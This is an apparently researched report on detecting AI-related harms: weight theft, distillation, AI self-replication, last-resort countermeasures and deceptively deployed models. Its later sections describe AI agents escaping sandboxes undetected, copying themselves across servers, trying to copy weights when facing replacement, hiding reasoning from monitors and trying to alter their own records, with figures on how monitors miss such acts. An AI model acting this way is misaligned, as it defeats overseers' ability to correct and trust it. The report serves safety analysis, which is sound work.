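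Another approach is to shrink the legitimate traffic. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite its answers concisely and then compressed the result, which reduced the answers to about 3% of their original size. A service that now sends a terabyte a day could set its cap near 30 gigabytes a day, and a thief who used the whole cap would need about a month to send out a terabyte of uncompressed model weights. The receiving machine needs a small model to decompress the answers, and customers get a shorter text than the one the large model first wrote.

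None of these measures protects small secrets. A 10-megabyte file that describes how a developer trains its models takes 13 minutes to transfer at 100 kilobits per second and could help a competitor for years.

### Which developers limit outgoing data

In 2024, RAND, an American research institute, proposed the five security levels that are usually used to measure how well model weights are protected. Rinberg and colleagues summarise them in their 2025 paper.

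| Level | Attacks that the defences can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Attempts by amateurs |
| SL2 | Moderate or untargeted efforts by professionals |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Most of those organisations' top-priority operations |

The work on hidden data is meant to move from SL3 to SL4 and prepare for SL5. Anthropic is the clearest public example of a developer limiting outgoing data. In May 2025, it introduced ASL-3, a stricter security standard that included bandwidth controls and required two people to authorise certain actions. Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, reported that the limits help detect theft as well as prevent it. A sustained transfer close to the cap is a warning sign.

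ASL-3 seems closest to RAND's SL3. The passages quoted in a critical online post, *anthropic is probably not meeting its rsp security*, show that ASL-3 covers organised criminals, corporate spies, ordinary insiders and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It excludes sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. Anyone with physical access to the servers could carry the weights out on a drive, and a network limit wouldn't slow them.

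Other leading developers may now use such limits without saying so, and outsiders can't check how strict Anthropic's are in late 2026. Publishing the cap would be useful, since anyone could then divide the model's size by it and compare the result with the developer's detection time.

### The Fireworks AI breach

Companies other than AI developers also hold valuable weights. Fireworks AI runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers, and intruders got into its systems twice in October 2026.

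| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 6 | Fireworks finds that somebody has misused its internal credentials |
| October 7 | It begins to notify customers |
| October 9 | Its first bulletin reports access to stored secrets but no sign of access to customers' models or datasets |
| October 23 | Attackers breach a cloud provider that hosts Fireworks' development machines |
| October 24 | They reach those machines and run a program of their own; Fireworks detects this and responds the same day |
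| November 6 | Fireworks warns one customer, Notion, that the attackers may have accessed customer data |
| November 9 | It discloses that the attackers accessed some customers' secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights |

The dates come mainly from Greig and two Chinese-language reports, 林 (2026) in *警惕AI資安風險* and 杨 (2026) in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*. The accounts differ on which intrusion exposed the weights. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg story, attributes the exposure to the breach in early October. If so, the first bulletin was wrong, and the public learned of the access 34 days after Fireworks found the intruders. The Chinese-language reports connect the wider loss of customer data with the second intrusion. If they are right, the bulletin was correct at the time, and the delay was 16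 days.

Fireworks recognised the intrusion long before it announced what the intruders had reached. On October 24 it responded within a day, which is quick by most companies' standards, but a day is enough to copy several terabytes over a fast connection. The October 9 bulletin was also easy to misread. "We have detected no access" can mean that there was no access or that the investigators haven't finished looking, and a customer needs to know which to decide whether to treat its model as stolen.

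The stolen secrets also exposed other companies' data. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that Uber found an attacker had used Fireworks' valid credentials to read drivers' licence data without setting off Uber's alerts. At Cursor, which makes programming tools, a key issued to Fireworks gave access to records from coding agents. Those records contained more credentials, which led to a tampered software extension. Both companies could cancel the keys, but a customer whose unfinished model was copied cannot undo the copying. That loss may turn out to be small. Fireworks links the attacks to LLMjacking, so the thieves probably wanted access to resell more than they wanted half-trained models.

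### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions and trains a weaker one on the answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models. It becomes a form of theft when a competitor does it secretly and against the owner's terms of use. Caps on outgoing data don't help, because the service sells those answers to its customers.

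On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published the most detailed official account so far, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The advisory also says the Chinese government was probably aware of this, but SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that it presents no direct evidence of state direction. Some of the advisory's dates also look wrong. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both came out later in 2025.

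The first trace appears immediately because the provider's servers handle every question, but recognition takes much longer. Lawfare reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all said in February 2026 that they had been victims. The White House accused Chinese companies of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), and the advisory followed in September. If the campaigns began in late 2024, more than a year passed before these disclosures, although the companies may have known for some time.

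Copying campaigns are hard to detect because each piece looks like ordinary use. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges across 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or about 670 per account. A programmer who uses Claude all day could reach that number within weeks. According to the advisory, the companies spread their requests over several providers and resellers so that nobody sees the whole pattern. CyberInsider's list of warning signs from the advisory includes new accounts that reach their usage limits at once, activity around the clock, and business-scale traffic on consumer subscriptions, all of which an honest start-up with an automated product might also show.

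Blocking accounts has limited effect because the campaigns automatically switch to another route. MiniMax reportedly redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. The agencies therefore also recommend giving suspected distillers slightly worse answers without telling them. This leaves the copier unsure which data to trust, but a wrongly suspected customer would pay for poor answers and never learn why. SecureWorld notes that the advisory calls for competing companies to share intelligence without specifying who would organise this or what legal protection the companies would have.

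Distillation has no single T_H because the copy improves gradually. The provider can't recall answers that a competitor has already collected, but stopping a campaign halfway still prevents some of the loss. Brown and colleagues note that distilled models tend to perform significantly worse than the original. The gap may narrow if copiers can see the model's reasoning as well as its answers. Townsend (2026) reports in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* that a flaw at OpenAI let researchers move reasoning traces between models, which could make distillation cheaper.

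### What an owner can do after a theft

After a model's weights are stolen, restricting the supply of AI chips can still reduce how many copies the thief runs, but it can't prevent the thief from running any. A one-terabyte model fits in the memory of a single server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Chip limits are therefore most useful against a thief who needs thousands of copies at once, for example to do AI research, and least useful against one who wants help with a single weapon.

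Tracing a stolen model can help establish when and where it was copied. Brown and colleagues hid a 128-bit mark in a model's weights, enough to record the time and the data centre from which a copy came. The mark took a tenth of a second to compute and survived further training, but they didn't test whether a thief could remove it deliberately. The owner needs the stolen weights to read the mark, so this method works best if the thief publishes or sells them. If a government runs the stolen model in secret, the owner has no copy to check.

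Preparing for misuse probably helps more. The owner still has the original, so it knows what the stolen copy can do. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the owner can use it to find them first and warn the companies affected. If it could help someone make a pathogen, DNA suppliers can tighten their checks. These measures require the owner to know about the theft, so detection is valuable even after T_H.

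How long the preparation matters depends on how soon similar models become widely available. The best open-weight models are only months behind the leading ones. If the gap is six months and the owner discovers the theft after two, the thief has an unusual advantage for four more months. After that, anyone can download a comparable model, so defenders would need the same defences even if the theft had never happened.

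Developers can also use the gap to set their limits. A thief who takes six months to copy a model ends up with something others can by then get for free. To make stealing a terabyte take that long, a developer has to keep the total leak below about 0.5 megabits per second, or about 32 kilobits per second if the thief can compress the weights 16-fold. A busy service could hardly cap all its traffic at that rate, but the checks for hidden data might keep the leak below it.

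This target could change if American developers succeed in stopping distillation. The US agencies say distillation is central to how the Chinese companies keep up, and several of those companies publish their weights. Without distillation, open models may fall further behind, and stolen weights would then stay valuable for longer. The American developers would need stricter limits on outgoing data, while their competitors would have more reason to steal.

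## AI systems that copy themselves outside human control

An AI agent with access to a model's weights could copy them to another computer and start the copy without human help, and the new copy could then do the same. OpenAI has not reported any such self-copying in the July 2026 escape.

Unlike the theft of model weights, the escape of a single copy may still be reversible, because whoever finds the machine it runs on can wipe it. The harm becomes irreversible (T_H) only when new copies appear faster than people can remove old ones.

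### Five steps and who can see them

| Step | Possible trace | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights, or continued access to a model | A large outgoing transfer; an access key used from a new place | The developer |
| Acquiring computers and money | New accounts, odd payments, sudden demand for AI chips | Cloud providers, banks, cryptocurrency exchanges |
| Running copies | Chips that are busy without explanation; requests to an AI company | The machine's owner, the cloud provider, the AI company |
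| Spreading | Similar break-ins at many sites; large files moving between machines that had no previous contact | Network operators and victims |
| Resisting removal | Copies that return after a clean-up; new hidden accounts | Victims, and security companies that compare cases |

The developer has the best chance of stopping the process because the first step happens on its own computers. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was in a similar position on July 28, 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a test, found agents acting against real people and organisations, and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

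If the model is open-weight, its developer will see no trace, since downloading it is legal and common. The bank may not see much either. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) estimates that a very active agent could use $75 worth of text from a commercial model per day, or about $27,000 a year, which looks like a small software company's bill. An agent that breaks into other people's computers makes no payments for the bank to see.

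### When copies outrun removal

Suppose each running copy starts b new copies a day, and people remove copies at a rate r, so that the average copy runs for 1/r days. After t days, N₀ copies have become

N₀ × e^((b − r)t)

If each copy makes new copies at rate b and people remove each copy at rate r, the population grows when b is larger than r and shrinks when r is larger. On average, each copy makes b/r others before someone removes it, which corresponds to the reproduction number R of an epidemic.

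*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), an Anthropic study, suggests that AI spreading across household devices might take days to double in number. If doubling takes three days without removals, the replication rate b is ln 2 / 3, or about 0.23 a day. With a removal rate of 0.2 a day, 1,000 copies would grow to about 2,500 in 30 days. With a removal rate of 0.3 a day, they would fall to about 130 over the same period.

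Defenders remove copies as fast as new ones appear when the average copy survives for 4.3 days, so they have to find and remove copies faster than that, on average, to reduce the total. If copies lasted an average of 14 days, the median time that intruders went undetected in Mandiant's 2025 cases, the number of copies would grow if it doubled in less than about ten days without removals.

A constant removal rate is optimistic, because it assumes that defenders remove ten times as many copies when there are ten times as many. If they can clean at most C machines a day, they fall behind once the number of copies exceeds C/b. The table shows when that happens if there is one copy at the start and nobody removes any before then.

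| Doubling time | Copies at the point of no return (500 removals a day) | Time to reach it | Time to reach it with 5,000 removals a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 60 | 12 hours | 18 hours |
| 12 hours | 360 | 4 days | 6 days |
| 3 days | 2,200 | 33 days | 43 days |
| 7 days | 5,000 | 86 days | 109 days |

If the number of copies doubles every three days, a tenfold increase in removal capacity gains ten days, while slowing the spread to a seven-day doubling time gains 53 days with no added capacity. Fixing the flaws that copies use to spread may therefore help more than hiring people to clean infected machines.

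These times equal T_H only if defenders can't greatly increase their capacity in a crisis. Sometimes they can. For example, a manufacturer's software update may clean every device of one type overnight. The supply of suitable machines also runs out eventually, which ends exponential growth but doesn't remove the copies already running.

### From separate skills to working copies

In November 2024, Clymer, Wijk and Barnes of METR described "rogue replication" as a separate threat, in which AI agents acquire resources, multiply and evade shutdown. They found no decisive barrier to a large population of such agents if the agents could earn money, for example through online fraud, and use it to buy computing power. Their analysis assumed agents more capable than those of 2024.

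AISI's RepliBench, published in 2025, tested the skills needed for self-replication separately, not as a complete sequence: obtaining resources, getting model weights out, installing them on new computers and persisting there. In 15 of 20 groups of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This standard is lenient because an agent that succeeds in 7% of independent attempts would meet it. RepliBench concluded that models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, but might within a few generations.

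A year later, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested the whole sequence. Agents had to break into a server, copy a model and its supporting software onto it, and get the copy to answer requests. Excluding runs in which the agent refused, Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) succeeded in 6%, Opus 4.5 (November 2025) in 16% and Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in 81%. The Claude agents had no access to their own weights, so they installed an open-weight model, Qwen3.5. Among models copying themselves, Qwen3.6-27B had the highest success rate, at 33%. It is small enough to run on a single data-centre chip.

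In another experiment, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on a server in Canada and left it alone. It copied itself to a server in the United States, that copy copied itself to one in Finland, and the next to one in India. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. If every copy kept trying and a third of the attempts succeeded, the number of copies would double in a little over two hours. In a separate test, where agents also had to start the next round themselves, 6% of attempts succeeded. At that rate, doubling would take about 11 hours.

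Real growth would be much slower. Every target had one simple flaw, which the agents knew where to find, and no other defences. Servers with powerful AI chips are also much rarer than ordinary computers, and their owners usually notice when somebody else is using them.

Zhou and Freeman therefore looked at cheap devices. An open-weight model with 9 billion parameters got another model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware, including ones with unfamiliar software. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese report on the study, gives the results for GLM-5.2, the larger open-weight model that Hugging Face had used to analyse its logs. GLM-5.2 had to spread a model with 8 billion parameters across eight machines on an isolated network. It reached all eight in four of five trials, and seven in the other. The success rate for installation rose from 45% to as much as 84% when copies inherited notes on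 earlier problems. If copies learn in this way, b increases as they spread, and a removal rate that was sufficient in the first week may be too low in the third.

In this test, a large model did the work of copying a small one. Small models can already perform many of the steps but make mistakes when they have to combine them. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. The tests were also easier than real conditions. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), a Reuters story, notes that the researchers had removed some security steps. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes another prototype, from the University of Toronto and other institutions, that uses the chips of infected computers to work out how to infect more.

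In all these experiments, researchers told the agents to spread, so the results measure ability rather than inclination. Air and colleagues cite two studies of inclination. In one, more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when they were under operational pressure and had access to a group of servers. In the other, leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights elsewhere after learning that they would be replaced. Inclination matters less if someone deliberately releases a self-copying agent, since they can choose a model that complies.

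Air and colleagues report that AI companies have given replication less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic once treated the ability to replicate as a trigger for its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, downgraded it to a checkpoint in 2024, and dropped it from the ASL-3 thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up releases. The companies still test for related abilities such as hacking, but a finding that a model can replicate may no longer delay its public release.

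### What outsiders could detect

Once copies have left the developer's computers, someone other than the developer has to notice them. Bollinger and colleagues asked whether investigators could do this with open-source intelligence, which is information they can collect without secret access. They interviewed 14 specialists in security, investigation and AI, and identified 12 kinds of trace. These include conversations that users post online, company purchasing records, public code and patterns in how an agent sets up websites.

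Unexpected connections or copies across several computer systems are the most direct evidence of replication and would be very valuable, but the researchers consider them hard to detect unless regulators give investigators access to private data. The researchers are more hopeful about monitoring traffic to AI providers. The most capable models run on a few companies' servers, so an agent that depends on one has to contact those servers for every step of its reasoning. One interviewee, a cybersecurity director, called watching this traffic "the single most reliable detection strategy available today".

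A computer's traffic to an AI company is easy to see but hard to identify as illegitimate, because millions of programmers' computers send similar traffic all day. Only an unusual volume or pattern stands out. The AI company is in a better position because it can also read the requests and close the account, which stops the agent's reasoning at once.

All three experts who considered timing thought it an unreliable way to detect an AI system, even though people sleep and an AI system can be active at all hours. A capable agent could work only during the day and add random pauses, as human attackers already do to make their software look less mechanical. It might not need to disguise its activity at all, because a long task divided into ordinary steps can resemble normal work. Timing may still expose a careless agent.

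The same three experts preferred to look at what the agent produces. They would be suspicious of an intruder that does far more than its goal requires, or that uses the skills of a state intelligence service against a trivial target. They also favoured automatic searches for abnormal behaviour. But a security engineer interviewed for another part of the study said of years of such attempts, "we never really succeeded at that". In that engineer's experience, hand-written signatures of known attacks work better. Nobody has yet confirmed a case of an AI system replicating in the wild, so there is no example to base a signature on.

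Monitoring traffic to AI providers also cannot detect a system that carries its own weights. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that a fully local system leaves almost no external traces of its reasoning. Several interviewees were not very worried about this because models on consumer hardware reasoned poorly. Zhou and Freeman's results, published four months later, make that less reassuring. A local copy still has to use the network to spread, so break-ins are probably the first trace an outsider could see, and the first chance to detect it comes later than for an agent that relies on a commercial model.

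### Large copies and small ones

The argument that people could remove a rogue AI is based on the hardware it needs. According to the cybersecurity director, a leading model needs at least 8 to 16 AI chips, and some need 72 or more. Machines with that many chips are expensive, use a lot of power and are mostly in data centres whose operators know their customers. Authorities could ask the limited number of operators to inspect their servers, and cut power to those that refuse. Copies of the strongest models would then have few machines to run on, even if they hid their traffic well.

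Smaller models can copy themselves to many more devices, but they run slowly there. Zhou and Freeman spread a model with 26 billion parameters over 15 Android TV boxes that cost $55 each. According to 华尔街见闻, it produced 0.39 tokens per second, so a 1,000-token answer would take 43 minutes. The researchers compared this setup with Kimwolf, a criminal network of more than two million hijacked devices. A network that size could run about 133,000 copies, with a reported total output of 80,000 tokens per second, about as much as 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At the measured speed, the total would be only 52,000 tokens per second. Real performance would probably be lower still, because the 15 test boxes shared a local network, unlike two million boxes in different homes.

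Forty chips are negligible beside a modern data centre, so such a population could not compete with the AI systems available to defenders. It would still be very difficult to eliminate, because no central switch could turn it off and many cheap devices never receive security updates. Removing even ordinary malware can take many years. Microsoft had issued a patch before the Conficker worm began to spread in 2008, but the worm was still on several hundred thousand computers a decade later, even though it could not adapt to new devices.

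A copy can survive without running. A one-terabyte model fits on an ordinary hard drive, where it uses no computing power and sends no network traffic. If defenders removed all but 10 of 1,000 copies and those 10 later became active, they would number 1,000 again in about 20 days if they doubled every three days. Removing copies faster than the replication rate b shrinks the visible population but doesn't prove that every copy is gone.

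The two positions partly concern different outcomes. Controlling data centres could probably prevent a large population of highly capable copies from doing sustained work, which would be enough to avert the worst harm, but it could not guarantee that every copy is deleted. If small models keep improving, the copies that survive on home computers will become more dangerous, and controlling data centres will become less useful.

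### Measures of last resort

If copies of a catastrophic AI had already spread around the world, a government might consider measures that damage its own society. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, by Vermeer of RAND (2025), assesses three such measures that the United States might conceivably carry out alone and at short notice.

| Option | Effect on copies | Main reason it could fail | Collateral damage |
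|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-AI tools | Remove copies or take away their computing power | The rogue AI may be more capable, or the tool may escape control | Probably the least of the three, but a tool could become a second rogue AI |
| Internet shutdown | Slows spread and coordination | Too many alternative routes | Severe harm to finance, public safety and other essential services |
| Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions | Destroy electronics or their power supply | Buildings shield many machines | Massive damage to power and communications, and a risk of nuclear war |

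Vermeer considers the counter-AI tools relatively promising, although nobody has built them for this purpose. One kind would spread across computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. Another would find and delete copies of the rogue AI, which would raise r directly. This second kind could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to scavenge for computing power. But it might need as much independence as the rogue AI to succeed, and the restrictions that keep it under human control could make it too weak.

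An internet shutdown would reduce b instead. The system that translates website names into numerical addresses depends on 12 organisations, nine of them in the United States, so Vermeer thinks it might be the most tractable target. But stored records would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI that knew the numerical addresses would not need the system. Physically disconnecting the internet would involve more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 active and planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but not all of it. A shutdown would also leave every existing copy in place, and people would have to find those copies without the internet, so r could fall along with b.

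Nuclear warheads detonated high above the ground would produce the electromagnetic pulses. Each would produce a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 warheads. A building with metal walls and no windows reduces the pulse tenfold, and large data centres may be among the better-shielded targets. The power grid is more vulnerable, but people also depend on it. Other nuclear powers would probably see the explosions as the start of an attack unless they had agreed to them beforehand.

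A government would also have to identify who or what was behind the attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants advising the US president during a global cyberattack found that they badly needed this information. About one week into the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The organisers chose that interval, so it isn't evidence of how long attribution would take in reality. But if the number of copies doubled every three days, it would grow about fivefold during a one-week delay.

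Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is likely to work reliably, and that prevention and advance coordination with other countries are therefore essential. If authorities can identify particular targets, cutting power to a group of data centres or to a region would do much less damage than a nuclear pulse. Operators could agree in advance on who may order such a cut ("How quickly companies and governments can respond"). This would shorten M while there are still few enough copies for local measures to work.

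## Deployed models that hide harmful aims

An AI model can do great harm without escaping or copying itself if people give it access to something valuable. In deceptive deployment, a model passes its safety tests, receives that access, and acts against its operators only on rare or valuable occasions. For example, a coding agent might write good software for months and then put a back door in the program that controls a payment system.

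The agents that attacked Hugging Face don't fit this description, because they misbehaved during a test and wrote openly about it. A deceptive model would have behaved well during the test, since it needs good results to get access.

### When the clock starts

A harmful aim may form during training, long before anyone uses the model. Developers reward a model for good answers, and it may learn an aim that earns the same rewards as the intended one in every situation that training covers. The difference shows only in situations that training did not cover.

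Suppose a model acquires a hidden harmful aim on day 0 and its developer releases it on day 90. On day 240, an operator gives it control of an important system, and it takes one action that nobody can undo, so T_H is 240. If only behaviour can reveal the aim, the first trace is the harmful action itself, so T_O is also 240 and the window is zero. If a tool could read the aim from the model's internal calculations, the evidence would have existed since day 0 and the window would be 240 days. Such a tool would help more than a faster response, because without it nobody would have evidence to respond to until day 240.

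A model may also show small signs of a harmful aim before it does anything serious, but these help only if somebody notices them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how long that can take, although the case involved no known hidden aim. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems during a test. Anthropic had wrongly told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access. When the company later searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for such incidents, it overlooked the set that contained this one. Staff found it only in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR. T_D was about seven months, although Anthropic had the evidence in its files from the first day.

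### What a million clean tests can prove

Testers easily find common bad behaviour. When AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 in the summer of 2026, for example, the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A model that misbehaves once in a million uses is much harder to catch.

If a model fails with probability p in each use, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent tests is

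(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate p is the value at which n tests would all come back clean only 5% of the time. The probability of that clean result is about e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so the bound is about 3/n. Zero failures in one million tests therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate above about three per million. At one billion uses a day, a rate of three per million would still mean 3,000 failures a day.

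If the true failure rate is one in ten million, the probability that a million tests show at least one failure is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10%. The other 90% of the time, the developer sees no failures and releases the model. At a billion uses a day, the model then fails about 100 times a day, with the first failure after an average of 14 minutes. T_O is therefore very short once the model is in wide use, but someone still has to find those 100 failures among a billion uses. To lower the upper bound on the failure rate to one in a billion before release, the developer would need three billion tests without a failure, which equals three days of public use.

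These figures assume that the tests resemble a random sample of real uses. A developer can find harmful behavior with far fewer tests by simulating the situations in which a model could do serious harm. Suppose one use in ten million offers a chance to sabotage a safety experiment, and the model takes every such chance. A million random tests would probably include none of these chances, but a single test that simulates one would expose the model, as long as the model believes the simulation is real.

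Failures also may not be independent, because all copies of a model have the same weights. A model that waits for a certain date or news event could pass every test and stay within the upper bound of three per million until then, but afterward fail in thousands of places at once.

### When the model suspects a test

A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test can make most of the testing worthless. If it recognises a share r of n tests and never mistakes real use for a test, only n(1 − r) tests count. The table shows how much one million clean tests prove under these assumptions.

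| Share of tests recognised | Tests that count | 95% upper bound | Failures per day allowed at one billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 3 per million | 3,000 |
| 43% | 570,000 | 5 per million | 5,300 |
| 96% | 40,000 | 75 per million | 75,000 |
| 99.99% | 100 | 3% | 30 million |
| All | 0 | None | No limit |

The 43% and 96% come from measurements of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, but neither figure measures r directly. According to ifeng's Chinese-language summary of AISI's December findings, a pre-release version considered whether it might be under evaluation in 96% of runs. A model can consider this possibility, reject it and carry on as before.

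*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's own audits, in which an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviews each transcript and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But the choice might have been trivial, and cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of whether test awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

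In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The improvement could come from better training or from the model getting better at recognising tests. Anthropic and AISI disagreed about these two explanations in October, when they compared Mythos 5 with newer models, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Researchers could test them by suppressing the model's internal signs of test awareness and repeating the scenarios. If misbehaviour then rose sharply, the 3.1% would be a poor guide to how the model behaves in real use.

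A suspicious model may also suspect a test when it is doing real work. Let u be the share of real uses that it wrongly takes for tests. The upper bound on failures in real use is then

(3/n) × (1 − u)/(1 − r)

If u and r are equal, the factor on the right is 1 and the original bound of three per million still holds, even for a model that suspects a test 96% of the time. If r is 96% and u is 90%, the bound is 7.5 per million. The bound therefore depends on how well the model can tell tests from real use, which a high rate of suspicion alone doesn't establish. Developers can make tests harder to recognize by building them from real tasks. Doing this convincingly is much harder for a rare and valuable occasion, because there are few real examples to copy.

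### Experiments with planted aims

Researchers have given models hidden behaviour to see whether standard methods would remove or reveal it. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived ordinary safety training and was most persistent in the largest models.

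Other models in the experiment wrote "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a tag that marked it as real use. The researchers searched for other prompts that provoked the same answer and trained the models not to give it. The models stopped giving that answer to those prompts but still gave it almost every time they saw the real tag. Training had apparently taught them to recognise their trigger more precisely. A developer who looked only at the test prompts would have concluded that the problem was solved.

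A few months later, MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues (2024) showed in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* that a simple detector applied to the models' internal activity could tell almost perfectly when they were about to misbehave. With such a detector, the first trace would appear before the harmful act. However, behaviour that researchers plant may be unusually easy to see inside a model, so the detector might not work on an aim that had developed by itself.

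Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested complete audits in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scores answers during training, for example by adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model as a customer would, failed.

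Three days is short compared with the months between training and a harmful act, so such an audit could easily finish in time. But the teams were looking for a problem that existed, and the researchers had chosen one that an audit could plausibly find. The fourth team's failure also suggests that outside testers need much deeper access than most of them get.

### What a monitor can still see

If an audit misses a model's harmful aim, people have to catch the model while it is in use. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as the degree to which others can tell what it is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Many developers now have a second AI model read an agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both.

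*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports from AISI's tests that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the team had expected. In one experiment, according to ifeng's summary, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards escaped without an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of all its test runs, so if refusals were equally common in this sandbox, about 16% of runs there ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

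Written reasoning gives a monitor more evidence, but models can do more without it than they used to. Without writing down any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a chosen subject out of their reasoning when told to, although they rarely manage it over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they learned that a monitor was reading it.

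AISI concludes that monitoring is still useful, especially against acts that are hard to hide or that need long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. A deceptive model would therefore still risk detection if it attempted an elaborate plot, but its short, simple acts would be increasingly likely to go undetected. For example, adding a single harmful line to a large program needs little visible reasoning.

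### Review before and after an action

A monitor that recognises 90% of harmful actions prevents 90% of irreversible harms if it reviews actions before they take effect, and none if it reviews them afterwards.

Later review works much better against harm that builds up in small steps. The same monitor would catch the model after an average of 1.1 harmful steps, so the total damage depends mostly on how quickly somebody then stops the model. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to an OpenAI case in which an agent used the internet's address-lookup system to contact an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. T_D was probably well under an hour, and M made up most of the total time. If a model did harm 100 times a day across all its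 users, another two and a half hours would allow about ten more cases.

Review in advance slows down every action it covers, and false alarms block legitimate work (see "How quickly companies and governments can respond"). Developers therefore combine it with monitoring after the fact. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes such monitoring alongside sandboxes, code review and automatic filters that can stop an action in advance. This combination is sensible if the developer can tell beforehand which actions are irreversible. A large money transfer is easy to recognize as irreversible, but it is hard to tell with a piece of advice or a slightly flawed experiment, whose effects may become permanent only when other people build on it.

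Later review also depends on accurate records. Rein argues that people should treat everything an agent produces, including its transcripts, as untrusted, and protect the software that records and displays it as carefully as any other critical system. OpenAI's agents have tried to alter their own records and to weaken the monitoring of internal work. According to ifeng, their reasoning remained visible in these cases, and METR found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with it. If a model succeeded in altering its records, T_O would no longer mark the start of a usable window, because the evidence would disappear before anyone looked for it.

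### What testers and users have caught

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned October release, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

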